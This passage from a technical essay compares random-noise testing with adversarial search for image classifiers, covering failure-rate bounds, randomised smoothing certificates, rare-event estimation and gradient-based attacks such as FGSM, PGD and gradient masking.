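Random noise twice as long as a successful attack therefore almost never revealed that the attack existed, even with 2,000 attempts per image. The medians don't show the large differences between class pairs. With noise ten times as long as the attack, the CIFAR-10 failure rate ranged from 4.73% for deer and horses to 58.79% for dogs and trucks.

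An image may count as failed even if nearly all the noise leaves the answer unchanged. For one picture of a cat, an attack of length 1.94 changed the answer to "aeroplane". Random noise of length 19.41 did so in only 83 of 2,000 draws, or 4.15%, although it changed some pixel values by more than their whole range. For one picture of an aeroplane, 4 of 2,000 noise draws succeeded at ten times the length of the attack.

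### Why noise failed less rarely than the bound predicts

Sutton and colleagues present the experiments as support for their theory, and the broad pattern does support it. But they do not compare the failure rates with their bound, and the rates are far higher than the bound allows. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so for noise ten times as long as ε the bound is ½(0.99)^1,536, or about 10⁻⁷ per draw. Over 2,000 draws, at most about 2 images in 10,000 should fail, but about 4,000 in 10,000 did. For noise five times as long as ε, the bound is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ per draw, yet 2.57% of the images failed. So either the boundaries are not flat or the nearest error is closer than the attack suggested.

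The attack may overestimate ε. It searches along a single line, so the length it finds is only an upper limit, as Sutton and colleagues state. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin write in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability* that this kind of search can closely approximate the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, but this holds only if the output is almost linear over that distance.

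A moderate error in the search could explain the CIFAR-10 results. Suppose the boundary is flat and the noise is ten times as long as the attack. An image then has an even chance of failing within 2,000 draws if its true ε is 61% of the attack's length. An attack 52 degrees from the normal would produce an error of that size. With the same calculation applied to the shorter noise, the CIFAR-10 results would follow if about 40% of the images had a true ε below 61% of the attack's length, 2.6% below 31%, and 0.17% below 12%.

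The attack missed closer errors for some images. Noise no longer than the attack changed the answer for a few images in many of the CIFAR-10 pairs, and for 1.84% of the test images in one pair of traffic signs. This should never have happened if the attack had found the true ε. The step lengths were about 0.02 apart, which probably contributed, because the recorded distance for an image almost on the boundary could be many times too large. The pair of traffic signs with the 1.84% rate also had the shortest attacks, with an average length of 0.24.

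Curved boundaries could also explain the results. Sutton and colleagues extended their theory to boundaries whose slope relative to a plane is limited, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the slope rises. Noise of length 10ε moves an input almost entirely parallel to the plane. Over that distance, a boundary with a slope of 0.1 can come closer by ε, the whole margin, and the theorem then gives no guarantee.

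Less bending than that would be enough. If the boundary curved towards the input equally in all directions with a radius of about 130ε, it would be about 0.4ε closer at a sideways distance of 10ε, and about half the images would fail within 2,000 draws. But the subspace experiments are evidence against this much bending, which would have reduced the distance Fawzi and colleagues found in subspaces of dimension d/100 to about 77% of the flat-boundary prediction. For their CIFAR-10 network, the average was 110%.

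This makes an inaccurate ε the more likely explanation. It is not certain, because the two groups used different networks and both relied on searches that can miss closer errors. Repeating Sutton and colleagues' experiment with an attack that recomputes the gradient at every step would help test this. If the estimates of ε fell by about 40% for many images, flat boundaries could account for the failures.

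The ImageNet results are harder to explain. With 150,528 values per image, the bound for noise ten times as long is around 10⁻³²⁹ per draw, or at most 999 times that after allowing for the 999 other labels. Sutton and colleagues suggest that the high dimension explains why so few images failed, and high dimension does make failures rarer. But flat boundaries could account for the 1.4% and 2.5% that did fail only if the true ε for those images were less than about 9% of the attack's length. Some photographs may lie almost on the boundary between two similar labels, where the spacing of the steps matters most, but the published figures do not show how many.

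### Training with noise

If random noise rarely reaches the nearest error, adding noise during training should do little to remove that error. Sutton and colleagues tested this on nine of the CIFAR-10 pairs. Each time they used an image in training, they added a new random number between −a and a to every pixel value. They then tested and attacked the trained networks without noise. The percentages below are medians over the nine pairs, and the last column averages the nine mean attack lengths, all calculated from their results for each pair.

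| Largest noise per value (a) | Test accuracy | Fooled by the attack | Mean attack length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 94.8% | 95.3% | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 88.8% | 98.0% | 0.82 |
| 1.0 | 84.0% | 97.1% | 1.01 |

Even the strongest noise did not reduce the share of images that the attack fooled, and it lowered accuracy by almost 12 percentage points. Noise of about the same average length drawn from a ball gave similar results.

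The amount of noise along any one direction explains much of this. With a = 0.1, the noise has a length of about 3.2, but it typically moves an image by only 0.06 along the normal to the boundary, much less than the average attack. With a = 1, it moves the image by about 0.6, which is enough to matter, but it also changes every pixel by up to its whole range, so the network has to learn from badly damaged images.

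Sutton and colleagues observe that attacks became longer as the training noise increased, but they warn that this small apparent gain may only reflect the loss of accuracy. Images near the boundary are the easiest to attack, and a less accurate network misclassifies more of them, which removes them from the count. The gain is also doubtful because attacks on the networks trained with a = 0.1 were shorter than attacks on those trained without noise, in all nine pairs. Training with mild noise may have moved the boundary closer, or it may have made the gradient a better guide, so that the same attack found closer errors. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations because the attack gives only an upper limit on ε.

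### When noise does reveal the weakness

Sutton and colleagues also construct a case in which random noise remains effective in any number of dimensions. They cut a ball of radius 1 in half, assign one class to each half, and place the decision boundary along the cut, leaving no gap between the classes. A point's distance from the cut is the size of one of its coordinates, which is typically about 1/√d in d dimensions. Bastounis and colleagues use the same property, for points on the surface of a sphere, to explain why typical inputs can lie close to the decision boundary of a perfectly accurate classifier.

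Noise of length r moves a point by about r/√d along the normal. As d grows, this movement and the distance to the boundary shrink at the same rate, so the failure rate stays above a positive constant, as Sutton and colleagues proved. For large d it approaches arctan(r)/π, which is about 3% per draw for r = 0.1 and 25% for r = 1. If a fixed gap, however small, separates the two halves, the failure rate again falls exponentially with d.

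They conclude that random tests miss the weakness because there is a margin between the data and the boundary. This is correct for noise of a fixed length, but the example still follows the √d law. As d grows, the points move closer to the boundary while r stays the same, so the noise becomes about r√d times as long as the typical ε. If the noise were instead ten times as long as each point's own ε, as in the image experiments, failures would again become exponentially rare.

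How a tester sets the noise level matters. Sutton and colleagues caution that their result does not carry over directly to noise with a fixed maximum norm, because the Euclidean length of such noise grows with √d. The same applies to Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation per pixel. This noise moves an input along the boundary's normal by about that standard deviation, whatever the dimension. With a standard deviation of 0.06, it crosses a flat boundary 0.12 away in about 2% of draws and one 0.6 away practically never, whether the image has 784 values or 150,528.

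## What a passed random test proves

Suppose a tester tries N independent random perturbations of one input, one at a time, and the network's answer never changes. If each perturbation causes a failure with probability p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 3/N, which is 0.15% after 2,000 draws without a failure and three in a million after a million.

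The 95% confidence means that if p were above 3/N, fewer than one in twenty such tests would find no failures. For 99.9% confidence, the limit is 6.9/N. The rule applies to any network, but the draws must be independent, and the limit holds only for the distribution they came from.

A limit found by perturbing one input many times also applies only to that input. If a tester instead perturbs each of 2,000 images once and sees no failure, the limit of 0.15% applies to the average failure rate over all such images, so one image in 700 could still fail under every random perturbation.

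### From clean draws to a distance

Converting a failure rate into a distance requires an assumption about the shape of the decision boundary. If it is flat, a random perturbation of length r moves the input along the normal by r/√d times a number that is nearly standard normal. After 2,000 clean draws, at most 0.15% of perturbations can cross the boundary, so it must be at least 2.97 standard deviations away. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, that is 2.97r/55.4, or about 0.05r. More draws raise the distance very slowly:

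| Clean draws | Failure rate is at most | Nearest error is farther than |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 0.05r |
| 1 million | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.08r |
| 200 million | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.10r |
| 10²⁹ | 3 × 10⁻²⁹ | 0.20r |

Ruling out errors within 0.5r would take more than 10¹⁹⁰ draws. A network can pass a million draws and still fail under a chosen perturbation one tenth as long as the noise. For a photograph with 150,528 values, a million clean draws rule out errors only within about 0.012r.

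These distances assume a flat boundary. If the boundary bends towards the input, or if the error region is a narrow spike, the nearest error can be much closer at the same failure rate. Without some assumption about shape, a random test with no failures gives an upper limit on the failure rate but no minimum distance to the nearest error.

### What follows when noise does cause errors

A failed random test supports a stronger conclusion, as Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Take one image and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ in every coordinate. Let μ be the share of these noisy copies that the network misclassifies, and let Φ⁻¹(μ) be the value that a standard normal number falls below with probability μ. If μ is less than one half, then

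median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

If σ is 0.1 and the network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an error. For an input with 3,072 values, the noise has a length of about 5.5, or 24 times that distance.

The result comes from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how fast a region grows when one adds every point within a given distance of it. Among all regions that contain 1% of the noisy copies, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) grows the most slowly. An error region of any other shape therefore grows to contain half of the copies within the same distance or less.

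The theorem applies to the noisy copies, not the clean image. For a linear classifier, the clean image is also exactly −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the nearest error, but for other classifiers its distance can be very different. For example, a classifier could be correct everywhere within 5.7 of the clean image and wrong everywhere beyond. Noise with σ = 0.1 almost always has a length between 5.3 and 5.8, and about 1% of draws exceed 5.7. The typical noisy copy is then only about 0.16 from an error, which is within the theorem's bound, but the clean image is 5.7 from one.

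The evidence for clean images is experimental. For each image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with PGD, an attack that takes repeated gradient steps. On several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the distance to that error was close to the prediction for a linear classifier for most images. In one ImageNet example, the network labeled 0.1% of the copies "miniature poodle" under noise with σ = 0.08. If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be 0.246 away, and the attack found one 0.189 away. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error only 0.024 away, so a prediction based on one label can miss a much closer boundary with another.

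Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are about as close as one should expect, given the errors that networks make in noise. This is a good argument against the idea that adversarial examples need an exotic explanation. A random test without failures is still not reassuring, because the inequality sets only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error. A lower failure rate raises that limit but doesn't guarantee that the nearest error is any farther away. Even raising the limit can be impractical. With σ = 0.6, they calculate that the failure rate must be below 10⁻¹⁵ before the limit exceeds 5. By the 3/N rule, confirming such a rate would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ draws without a failure.

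Noise tests are more useful for exposing defences that don't work. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences for ImageNet networks, including JPEG compression and random resizing, which other researchers had already broken with better attacks. None had improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a simple noise test would have raised suspicion much earlier. Passing that test doesn't prove that a defence works, though. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) describe a network with compressed convolution layers that resists Gaussian noise but not gradient-based attacks.

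### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing changes the classifier so that random draws can guarantee safety from chosen perturbations. Lecuyer and colleagues introduced it as a provable defence, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out the exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

Start with any classifier f, called the base classifier, and choose a noise level σ. The smoothed classifier g answers with the label that f gives most often when Gaussian noise with that standard deviation is added to the input. Let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. Then no perturbation shorter than

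R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the answer of g. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, one can use the simpler and slightly more cautious formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof again uses a half-space. Moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. For a given p_A, this move raises the probability of error most when the errors fill a half-space that the cloud moves directly toward. The probability of the original label then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Cohen and colleagues also proved that this radius cannot be increased without knowing more about f, because for any longer perturbation some base classifier with the same probabilities would make g change its answer.

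Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Draw 100,000 new copies and count how often f gives that label.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower limit for p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, report the label and the radius. Otherwise, decline to certify the input.

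Suppose σ is 0.5 and f gives the same label to 99,000 of the 100,000 copies. The lower limit for p_A is about 0.989, Φ⁻¹ of that is 2.29, and the certified radius is 1.15. For a small colour image, the noise has a length of about 28, so the guarantee covers perturbations up to about 4% of that length.

If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius is 3.8σ. The flat-boundary conversion gives the same distance for f, from the same draws at the same confidence. But that conversion assumes a flat boundary, while the radius for g follows from a theorem that holds for every f.

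This guarantee applies only to g. The base classifier f may misclassify a point 0.1 away from the input, and g will still classify that point correctly if f gives the right label to most of the noisy copies around it. An operator who certifies g but deploys f to avoid the extra draws therefore has no guarantee. Even for g, a certificate shows only that small perturbations will not change the answer, which may still be wrong.

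Deploying g requires a base classifier that works well on very noisy inputs, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with noise. They also had to run it many times for each answer. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the procedure declined to answer 12% of the time with 100 noisy copies per photograph and 1% of the time with 10,000. An attacker can make the procedure abstain by using a perturbation just shorter than R, which makes the two leading labels almost equally common.

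On ImageNet, the smoothed classifiers were correct and certified at radius 0.5 for 49% of test images, at radius 1 for 37%, and at radius 3 for 12%. A perturbation of length 1 could change one pixel value over its whole range, or 1,000 values by about 3% of the range each. Certifying one image took 110 seconds.

### Smoothing in 2025 and 2026

The main improvement since then has been denoised smoothing, which removes the noise before classifying. A diffusion model (a network trained to recover images from noise) cleans each noisy copy, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, report that denoised smoothing with σ = 0.5 certifies 64.4% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 and 52.4% at a radius of 1.

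Choosing σ remains a problem because raising it allows larger certified radii but makes the classifier less accurate. Sun and colleagues therefore train a second network to choose a noise level for each input. The theorem applies only if that choice stays the same within the certified radius, so they smooth and certify the second network too. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that each method certified at a given radius. At radius 0, this is the percentage classified correctly, with no robustness required. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier in the last row but not those in the first three.

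| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 19.5 | 0 |
| σ = 1 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| chosen for each input | 70.5 | 45.3 | 17.8 | 6.7 |

The zeros result from the number of draws. With 10,000 copies at 99.9% confidence, even a clean run certifies a radius of only 3.2σ, which is 0.8 for σ = 0.25 and 1.6 for σ = 0.5.

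Choosing the noise level for each input avoids the worst results at both small and large radii. But a single well-chosen noise level does better at small radii, and on ImageNet the best single level beat the new method at every radius reported, from 0 to 2. The method is therefore most useful when the operator does not know in advance which radius will matter. It takes about 23 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14 for standard smoothing.

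*LipNeXt* (2026), which scales up networks with a built-in limit on their steepness, objects to smoothing for two reasons. Certification takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, and up to about 0.1% of certificates may be false, which it considers unacceptable where security is critical. The number of runs is a serious obstacle. The false certificates are a smaller one, because the number of runs grows only logarithmically as the permitted error shrinks. If every noisy copy of the image gets the same label, reducing the chance of a false certificate from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many runs for the same radius. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to the confidence level.

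Smoothing is also used outside images. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies it to a language model that detects attacks in network traffic. The smoothed model withstood adversarial attacks more often than its certificates guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points, which the paper attributes to conservative statistics from only 200 draws. The gap may also be due to weak attacks, since they targeted a different model. The certified and measured percentages also have different denominators, because the certified one counts wrong answers on unaltered traffic as failures, while the measured one excludes them.

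### The case for measuring failure rates

When perturbations occur by chance, as with sensor noise, a failure that only a search can find may never happen in practice. If a system processes 30 camera frames per second and each frame has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a noise-induced error, the system will average one error about every nine hours, a rate that a random test can measure.

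An engineer who chooses a network only by a worst-case test, such as resistance to attacks, can also end up with one that is less accurate in fog or noise. Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with one trained on adversarial examples. Averaged over a set of common corruptions, the adversarially trained network was more accurate, at 80.9% against 76.3%. But it was only 55% accurate under the most severe loss of contrast, compared with 86% for the ordinary network, and it also did much worse in heavy fog. For handwritten digits, a network trained to resist small changes to every pixel was less accurate in strong Gaussian noise, at 78% against 97%.

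Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose a measure that needs only a network's inputs and outputs to estimate an upper limit on its mean squared error under random noise. The limit holds with high probability, but because it applies to average error, a rare large error can leave it almost unchanged.

A failure rate depends on the true distribution of perturbations, which the tester rarely knows, a problem that *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) sets out to address. A network tested with Gaussian noise may encounter motion blur instead, and the 3/N limit then no longer applies. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) also argues that no finite sample can verify that a failure rate is below a threshold, so the guarantee itself holds only with some probability. This is true but not very serious, because it applies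 to every measured risk, and a tester can report the confidence level along with the limit. Not knowing the distribution is a more serious problem, because more draws from the wrong distribution do not help.

### How typical an attack is

Rossolini compared attacks with random noise on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, drawing up to 700,000 random perturbations per image and counting an image as failed if any of them caused an error. Attacks still fooled the network on far more images, except when the perturbations were large. By the 3/N rule, an image with no errors in 700,000 draws has a failure rate below about four in a million. That rate may be acceptable for sensor noise, but if the decision boundary is flat, passing the test only rules out errors within about 0.011r of the image.

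Rossolini then tested perturbations between random noise and the attack itself. Let v be the unit vector in the direction of a successful attack. Each test perturbation is a standard Gaussian vector plus κ times v, rescaled to the length of the attack. With κ = 0 this is isotropic noise, and as κ grows the perturbations concentrate around the direction of v. The directional risk is the share of these perturbations that cause an error, estimated from 256 draws per image. Rossolini uses κ equal to the fourth root of the input dimension, about 19.7 for ImageNet, as a reference point near isotropic noise.

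The table shows results for ResNet-50 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. FGSM takes one gradient step and PGD-20 takes 20. DN, Rossolini's attack, averages gradients over noisy points to find directions that still cause errors when noise is added.

| Attack and permitted size | Success rate | Risk at κ ≈ 20 | κ needed for a risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20, maximum norm 4/255 | 100% | 1.5% | 244 |
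| FGSM, maximum norm 4/255 | 92.9% | 9.4% | 52 |
| DN, maximum norm 4/255 | 99.0% | 10.6% | 41 |
| PGD-20, Euclidean length 1 | 99.9% | 5.3% | 68 |
| FGSM, Euclidean length 1 | 80.1% | 11.7% | 39 |
| DN, Euclidean length 1 | 95.7% | 12.8% | 31 |

PGD-20 fooled the network on 100% of the photographs (rounded), but only 1.5% of the perturbations mildly biased towards its direction caused an error. An attack's success rate is therefore a very poor estimate of the failure rate under noise. Ranking attacks by success rate also does not rank them by how much they reveal about noise, since FGSM is weaker than PGD-20 but had a higher directional risk.

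In the rows for the maximum norm, the random perturbations are considerably weaker than the attacks, so the figures need some care. Rescaling a Gaussian vector so that its largest entry is 4/255 leaves most entries much smaller. With 150,528 entries, its Euclidean length is less than a quarter of that of an FGSM perturbation, which changes every pixel value by the full 4/255. The rows with a Euclidean length of 1 don't have this problem, and there the risk for PGD-20 is 5.3%.

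Perturbations with a κ of 20 also differ from isotropic noise more than their angle to v suggests. Their component along v is about 5% of their length, so the angle is still 87 degrees, but isotropic noise has a component that large along a given direction with a probability of only about 10⁻⁸⁶. The risks in the table are therefore not failure rates for isotropic noise, which are probably lower. Rossolini presents this κ as an empirical reference point and finds that it already ranks images by risk noticeably differently from isotropic noise.

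A low directional risk can mean that the failure region is narrow, but it can also mean that the boundary is too far away for nearly random perturbations to reach, or that v is at a large angle to the boundary's normal. Rossolini interprets the low risk for PGD as a sign that it exploits very narrow failure regions, but the measurements don't establish this. For example, suppose the boundary is flat, perpendicular to v, and one tenth of the attack's length away. Errors then fill half of the input space, but perturbations with 5% of their length along v never reach them, so the directional risk is zero. The advice to report directional risk alongside attack success is sound in all of these cases.

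Rossolini also found that when κ was 5, the high-risk images were mostly ones the network had classified with low confidence. Confidence may therefore help identify inputs that random noise is likely to affect, although it is a poor guide to whether an attacker can change the network's answer.

### Estimating very rare failures

Between counting failures and searching for the worst case, there are methods that estimate failure rates far too small to observe directly. A plain random test records only whether each draw failed and ignores how close it came. Webb and colleagues use that discarded information. They track each input's margin, the highest wrong score minus the right one, which reaches zero at a failure. Their method, adaptive multi-level splitting, then works in stages:

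1. Draw a set of random perturbations and calculate their margins.
2. Keep a fixed share with the highest margins, such as the top tenth, and take the lowest margin among them as a threshold.
3. Copy the survivors until the set is full again, and move each copy around at random, rejecting moves that fall below the threshold.
4. Repeat with a higher threshold each time until it reaches zero.
5. Multiply the shares that survived each stage.

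The random moves follow the original distribution, so the product of the stages' survival rates estimates the true failure rate. *SAFARI* (2022) uses a closely related method, subset simulation. In its example, five stages, each with a survival rate of 0.1, give a failure rate of 10⁻⁵. A plain test would need about ten million draws to estimate that rate to within 10%.

The advantage grows as failures become rarer, because the number of stages depends on the logarithm of the failure rate. Suppose each stage uses 1,000 perturbations and moves each one 100 times. Estimating a failure rate of 10⁻⁵⁰ then takes 50 stages and about five million runs of the network, but no plain test could detect a rate that low. Unlike a plain test, the method also usually produces examples of the failures.

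The result is still an estimate, and *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) warns that it can be very inaccurate if each stage uses too few samples. Cohen and colleagues chose not to use Webb and colleagues' method in their certificates because it appeared to lack a formal guarantee of accuracy. If no failures exist, the stages would continue forever, so Webb and colleagues stop and report a rate of zero whenever the estimate falls below a chosen minimum.

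The method also depends on margins rising as inputs get closer to a failure. If an error occupies a narrow region surrounded by inputs with ordinary margins, the inputs kept at each stage are no closer to it than those discarded, and the method will probably miss it.

Even an accurate estimate of the failure rate does not measure the distance to the nearest error. For an image with 3,072 values and a flat decision boundary, a failure rate of 10⁻⁵⁰ under random noise of length r means the nearest error is only about 0.26r from the image.

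## Methods for finding sensitive directions

Random tests estimate how often noise causes an error, but finding the nearest error requires a search. The method depends on what the tester can access. A tester who has the network's weights can compute exact gradients by backpropagation and use them in single gradient steps, repeated steps or power iteration. If the network returns only its scores, the tester can estimate a gradient from many queries.

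### One gradient step

Let g be the gradient of the loss at the input x. If the loss is nearly linear over a distance r, the perturbation of that length that raises it most is

δ = r · g / ‖g‖,

and it raises the loss by about r‖g‖. With a limit of a on the maximum norm, every entry may change by up to a, so each should move by the full amount in whichever direction raises the loss. That gives δ = a · sign(g), and the loss rises by about a times the sum of the absolute entries of g. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this version as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Either step costs one forward and one backward pass.

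A single step misses errors if the gradient changes along the way, and it can also overshoot. Both problems appear in Rossolini's tests on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. With a = 4/255, FGSM caused a vision transformer, ViT-B, to misclassify 64.5% of them, while five shorter steps succeeded on 96.2% and twenty on 99.7%. Because FGSM always moves the full distance, it can do worse with a larger a, even though every perturbation allowed before is still allowed. Doubling a to 8/255 lowered its success rate from 92.9% to 90.9% on ResNet-50 and from 87.1% to 83.8% on WideResNet-101.

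The single step is least reliable on networks that were trained to resist it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports results for CIFAR-10 networks trained with R-FGSM, a single-step method with a random start. Under AutoAttack, a much stronger test described below, these networks classified 43% of the images correctly at a perturbation size of 8/255 and none at 12/255. Networks trained with another method still classified 28% correctly at 12/255, so the larger perturbation alone doesn't explain the drop to zero. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) recounts one explanation, that training against single steps has a degenerate solution where a linear function no longer approximates the loss reliably. The single step then points in the wrong direction, while other perturbations of the same size still fool the network.

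### Repeated steps with restarts

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, recomputes the gradient as it goes. (Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss.) It works as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the permitted distance of x.
2. Compute the gradient there and take a step of size α along it, or along its sign if the limit is on the maximum norm.
3. If the perturbation is now too large, project it back to the nearest permitted point. For the Euclidean norm this means rescaling it to length r, and for the maximum norm cutting each entry back to a or −a.
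4. Repeat for a set number of steps.
5. Restart from other random points, and count the image as fooled if any run succeeds.

The update for the maximum norm is x ← Π(x + α · sign(g)), where g is the gradient at the current point, α is the step size, and Π is the projection. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses a typical configuration of 20 steps and three random starts, with α equal to a quarter of the permitted perturbation size. This takes 60 forward and backward passes per image.

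The restarts matter because the loss can have many local peaks, and each run climbs only one. A poorly chosen step size can also make the search fail. In Rossolini's experiments with the Euclidean norm, each step had a length of 0.25, so five steps could move an image at most 1.25 from where the search started. Raising the permitted perturbation length from 1 to 2 therefore increased the five-step attack's success rate on ViT-B only from 55.0% to 55.5%, while the 20-step attack's rose from 86.6% to 91.4%.

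It is hard to tell from the search itself whether it has worked. On small networks that classify pictures of clothing, Durgule's loss curves levelled off before the 20th step, which Durgule takes as a sign that 20 steps were enough. But in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD with several fixed step sizes for 1,000 steps, and the loss typically levelled off after a few steps, below what their own variant reached.

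Auto-PGD, a variant of projected gradient descent, starts with steps twice as long as the largest permitted perturbation. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it resumes from the best point found so far. The tester only has to choose the number of steps.

Durgule also found that the average loss curves and the steadiness of the gradient's direction looked similar for networks with substantially different accuracy under attack, so a smooth search is not evidence that a network is robust. The number of steps before the label first changed distinguished the networks better.

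### Power iteration

PGD needs a loss, and hence an answer to attack. Power iteration instead finds the direction that changes the whole list of outputs most. Start with a random unit vector v, and repeatedly replace it with

v ← JᵀJv / ‖JᵀJv‖,

where J is the Jacobian at x. Multiplying by JᵀJ multiplies the component of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value. The component along the steepest direction grows fastest, and after enough rounds it dominates. Nobody has to store J, because automatic differentiation can compute Jv and then Jᵀ(Jv) directly, at the cost of a few passes through the network per round.

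Each round reduces the tangent of the angle between v and the steepest direction by a factor of at least (σ₁/σ₂)², where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two largest singular values. For an input with 3,072 values, a random start typically has a tangent of about 55. Getting within 6 degrees then takes at most this many rounds:

| σ₁ ÷ σ₂ | Rounds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 1.1 | 34 |
| 1.01 | 318 |

The first row is the earlier example of a network with one singular value of 10 and all others equal to 1. Random tests barely detect its steep direction, but two rounds of power iteration find it. If the network has a single output, one round is enough, because JᵀJv is then a multiple of the gradient for any v.

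Slow convergence is less serious than it may appear from the last row. If σ₁ and σ₂ are nearly equal, v may not settle on one direction, but the network is almost equally sensitive along the directions it moves between. The estimate of σ₁ is the length of Jv, which cannot exceed the true value, so any error from stopping early is an underestimate of the sensitivity.

Power iteration uses only the slopes at x, so it cannot detect a steep region a short distance away. It also leaves the sign of v undetermined. Steps along v and −v have equally large effects only as long as the network is nearly linear, so a tester should try both. The direction that changes the outputs most may also not be the one that changes the answer. Researchers use these singular directions inside language models to steer behaviour, which the next section covers.

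### Estimating the gradient from outputs alone

Suppose the tester can only send inputs to a network and read the scores. Let f be the gap between the top score and the runner-up, and let g now be the gradient of that gap. For a random unit vector u and a small h, the quotient

s = (f(x + hu) − f(x)) / h

is approximately the slope g · u. With 300 random directions, this takes 301 queries, because all the probes share the one at x. For an input with 3,072 values, one can use these 300 slopes in two ways.

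The first method is to keep the steepest of the 300 random probes. The cosine between a random direction and g is nearly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√3,072 ≈ 0.018. A normal variable falls more than 3.05 standard deviations from its mean about 0.23% of the time, so the chance that none of the 300 probes does is 0.9977³⁰⁰, or about one half. The steepest probe, reversed if necessary, therefore has a cosine of about 3.05 × 0.018 ≈ 0.055.

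The second way is to combine all 300 slopes. Each slope gives a linear equation for g, and together the equations determine the part of g that lies in the 300-dimensional subspace spanned by the probes. As in the √(d/m) law, a random m-dimensional subspace contains on average a fraction m/d of a fixed vector's squared length, here 300/3,072 = 0.098. The cosine between g and its part in the subspace is therefore √0.098 = 0.31. Simply adding the probes, each multiplied by its slope, does almost as well, with a cosine of √(m/(m + d)) = 0.30.

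If the decision boundary is flat, a step of about 3.2ε along the combined estimate reaches it, compared with 18ε along the best single probe. A tester who used 300 random perturbations of length 10ε as a pass-or-fail test would almost certainly see no failure. Such a test records only whether the answer changed and discards the slopes, which show where the boundary is.

Recovering the whole gradient in d dimensions takes d probes at right angles to one another, whereas backpropagation needs one backward pass. For a photograph with 150,528 values, 300 probes give an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is only 0.045, and reaching 0.31 takes about 14,700 probes. The probes must also be short enough for the network to be nearly linear, but long enough for the change in score to be much larger than the rounding error. If the network returns only a label, the probes can't measure slopes.

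Some attacks do not estimate the gradient. Square Attack, for example, tries random changes to the image and keeps each change that improves the attack's objective. Croce and Hein allow it 5,000 queries per image.

### Why a failed search is weak evidence

A search limits ε only if it succeeds, and then only from above. A failed search is in one way weaker evidence of robustness than a passed random test. The random test's independent draws put an upper limit on the failure rate, but the points on a search path are not independent draws from any distribution, so they give no such limit.

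The best-known cause of failure is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the network's gradients don't help find them. The two-label classifier used earlier to test the Fisher score shows how this happens. Its scores differ by 1, and the gradient of this gap has length 1, so the boundary is about 1 away. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is ln(1 + e^(−gap)), and its gradient has length 1/(1 + e) = 0.27, which is large enough for an attack.

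Multiplying both scores by 200 also leaves the boundary unchanged, but the gap at x is now 200, and the gradient of the loss has a length of about 200 × e^(−200), or 3 × 10⁻⁸⁵. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds a number that small to zero, so neither FGSM nor PGD moves the input, and neither finds an error.

Croce and Hein found almost exactly this problem in a CIFAR-10 network published by Atzmon and colleagues. The network classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly and 79.67% under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, so it looked almost unaffected by the attack. Dividing the network's scores by a constant restored the gradient. Changing the loss also worked. The new loss divides the gap between the right score and the highest wrong one by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so a common factor cancels out and rescaling cannot hide the gradient. When the attack used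 this loss and targeted specific wrong labels, accuracy fell to 41.16%.

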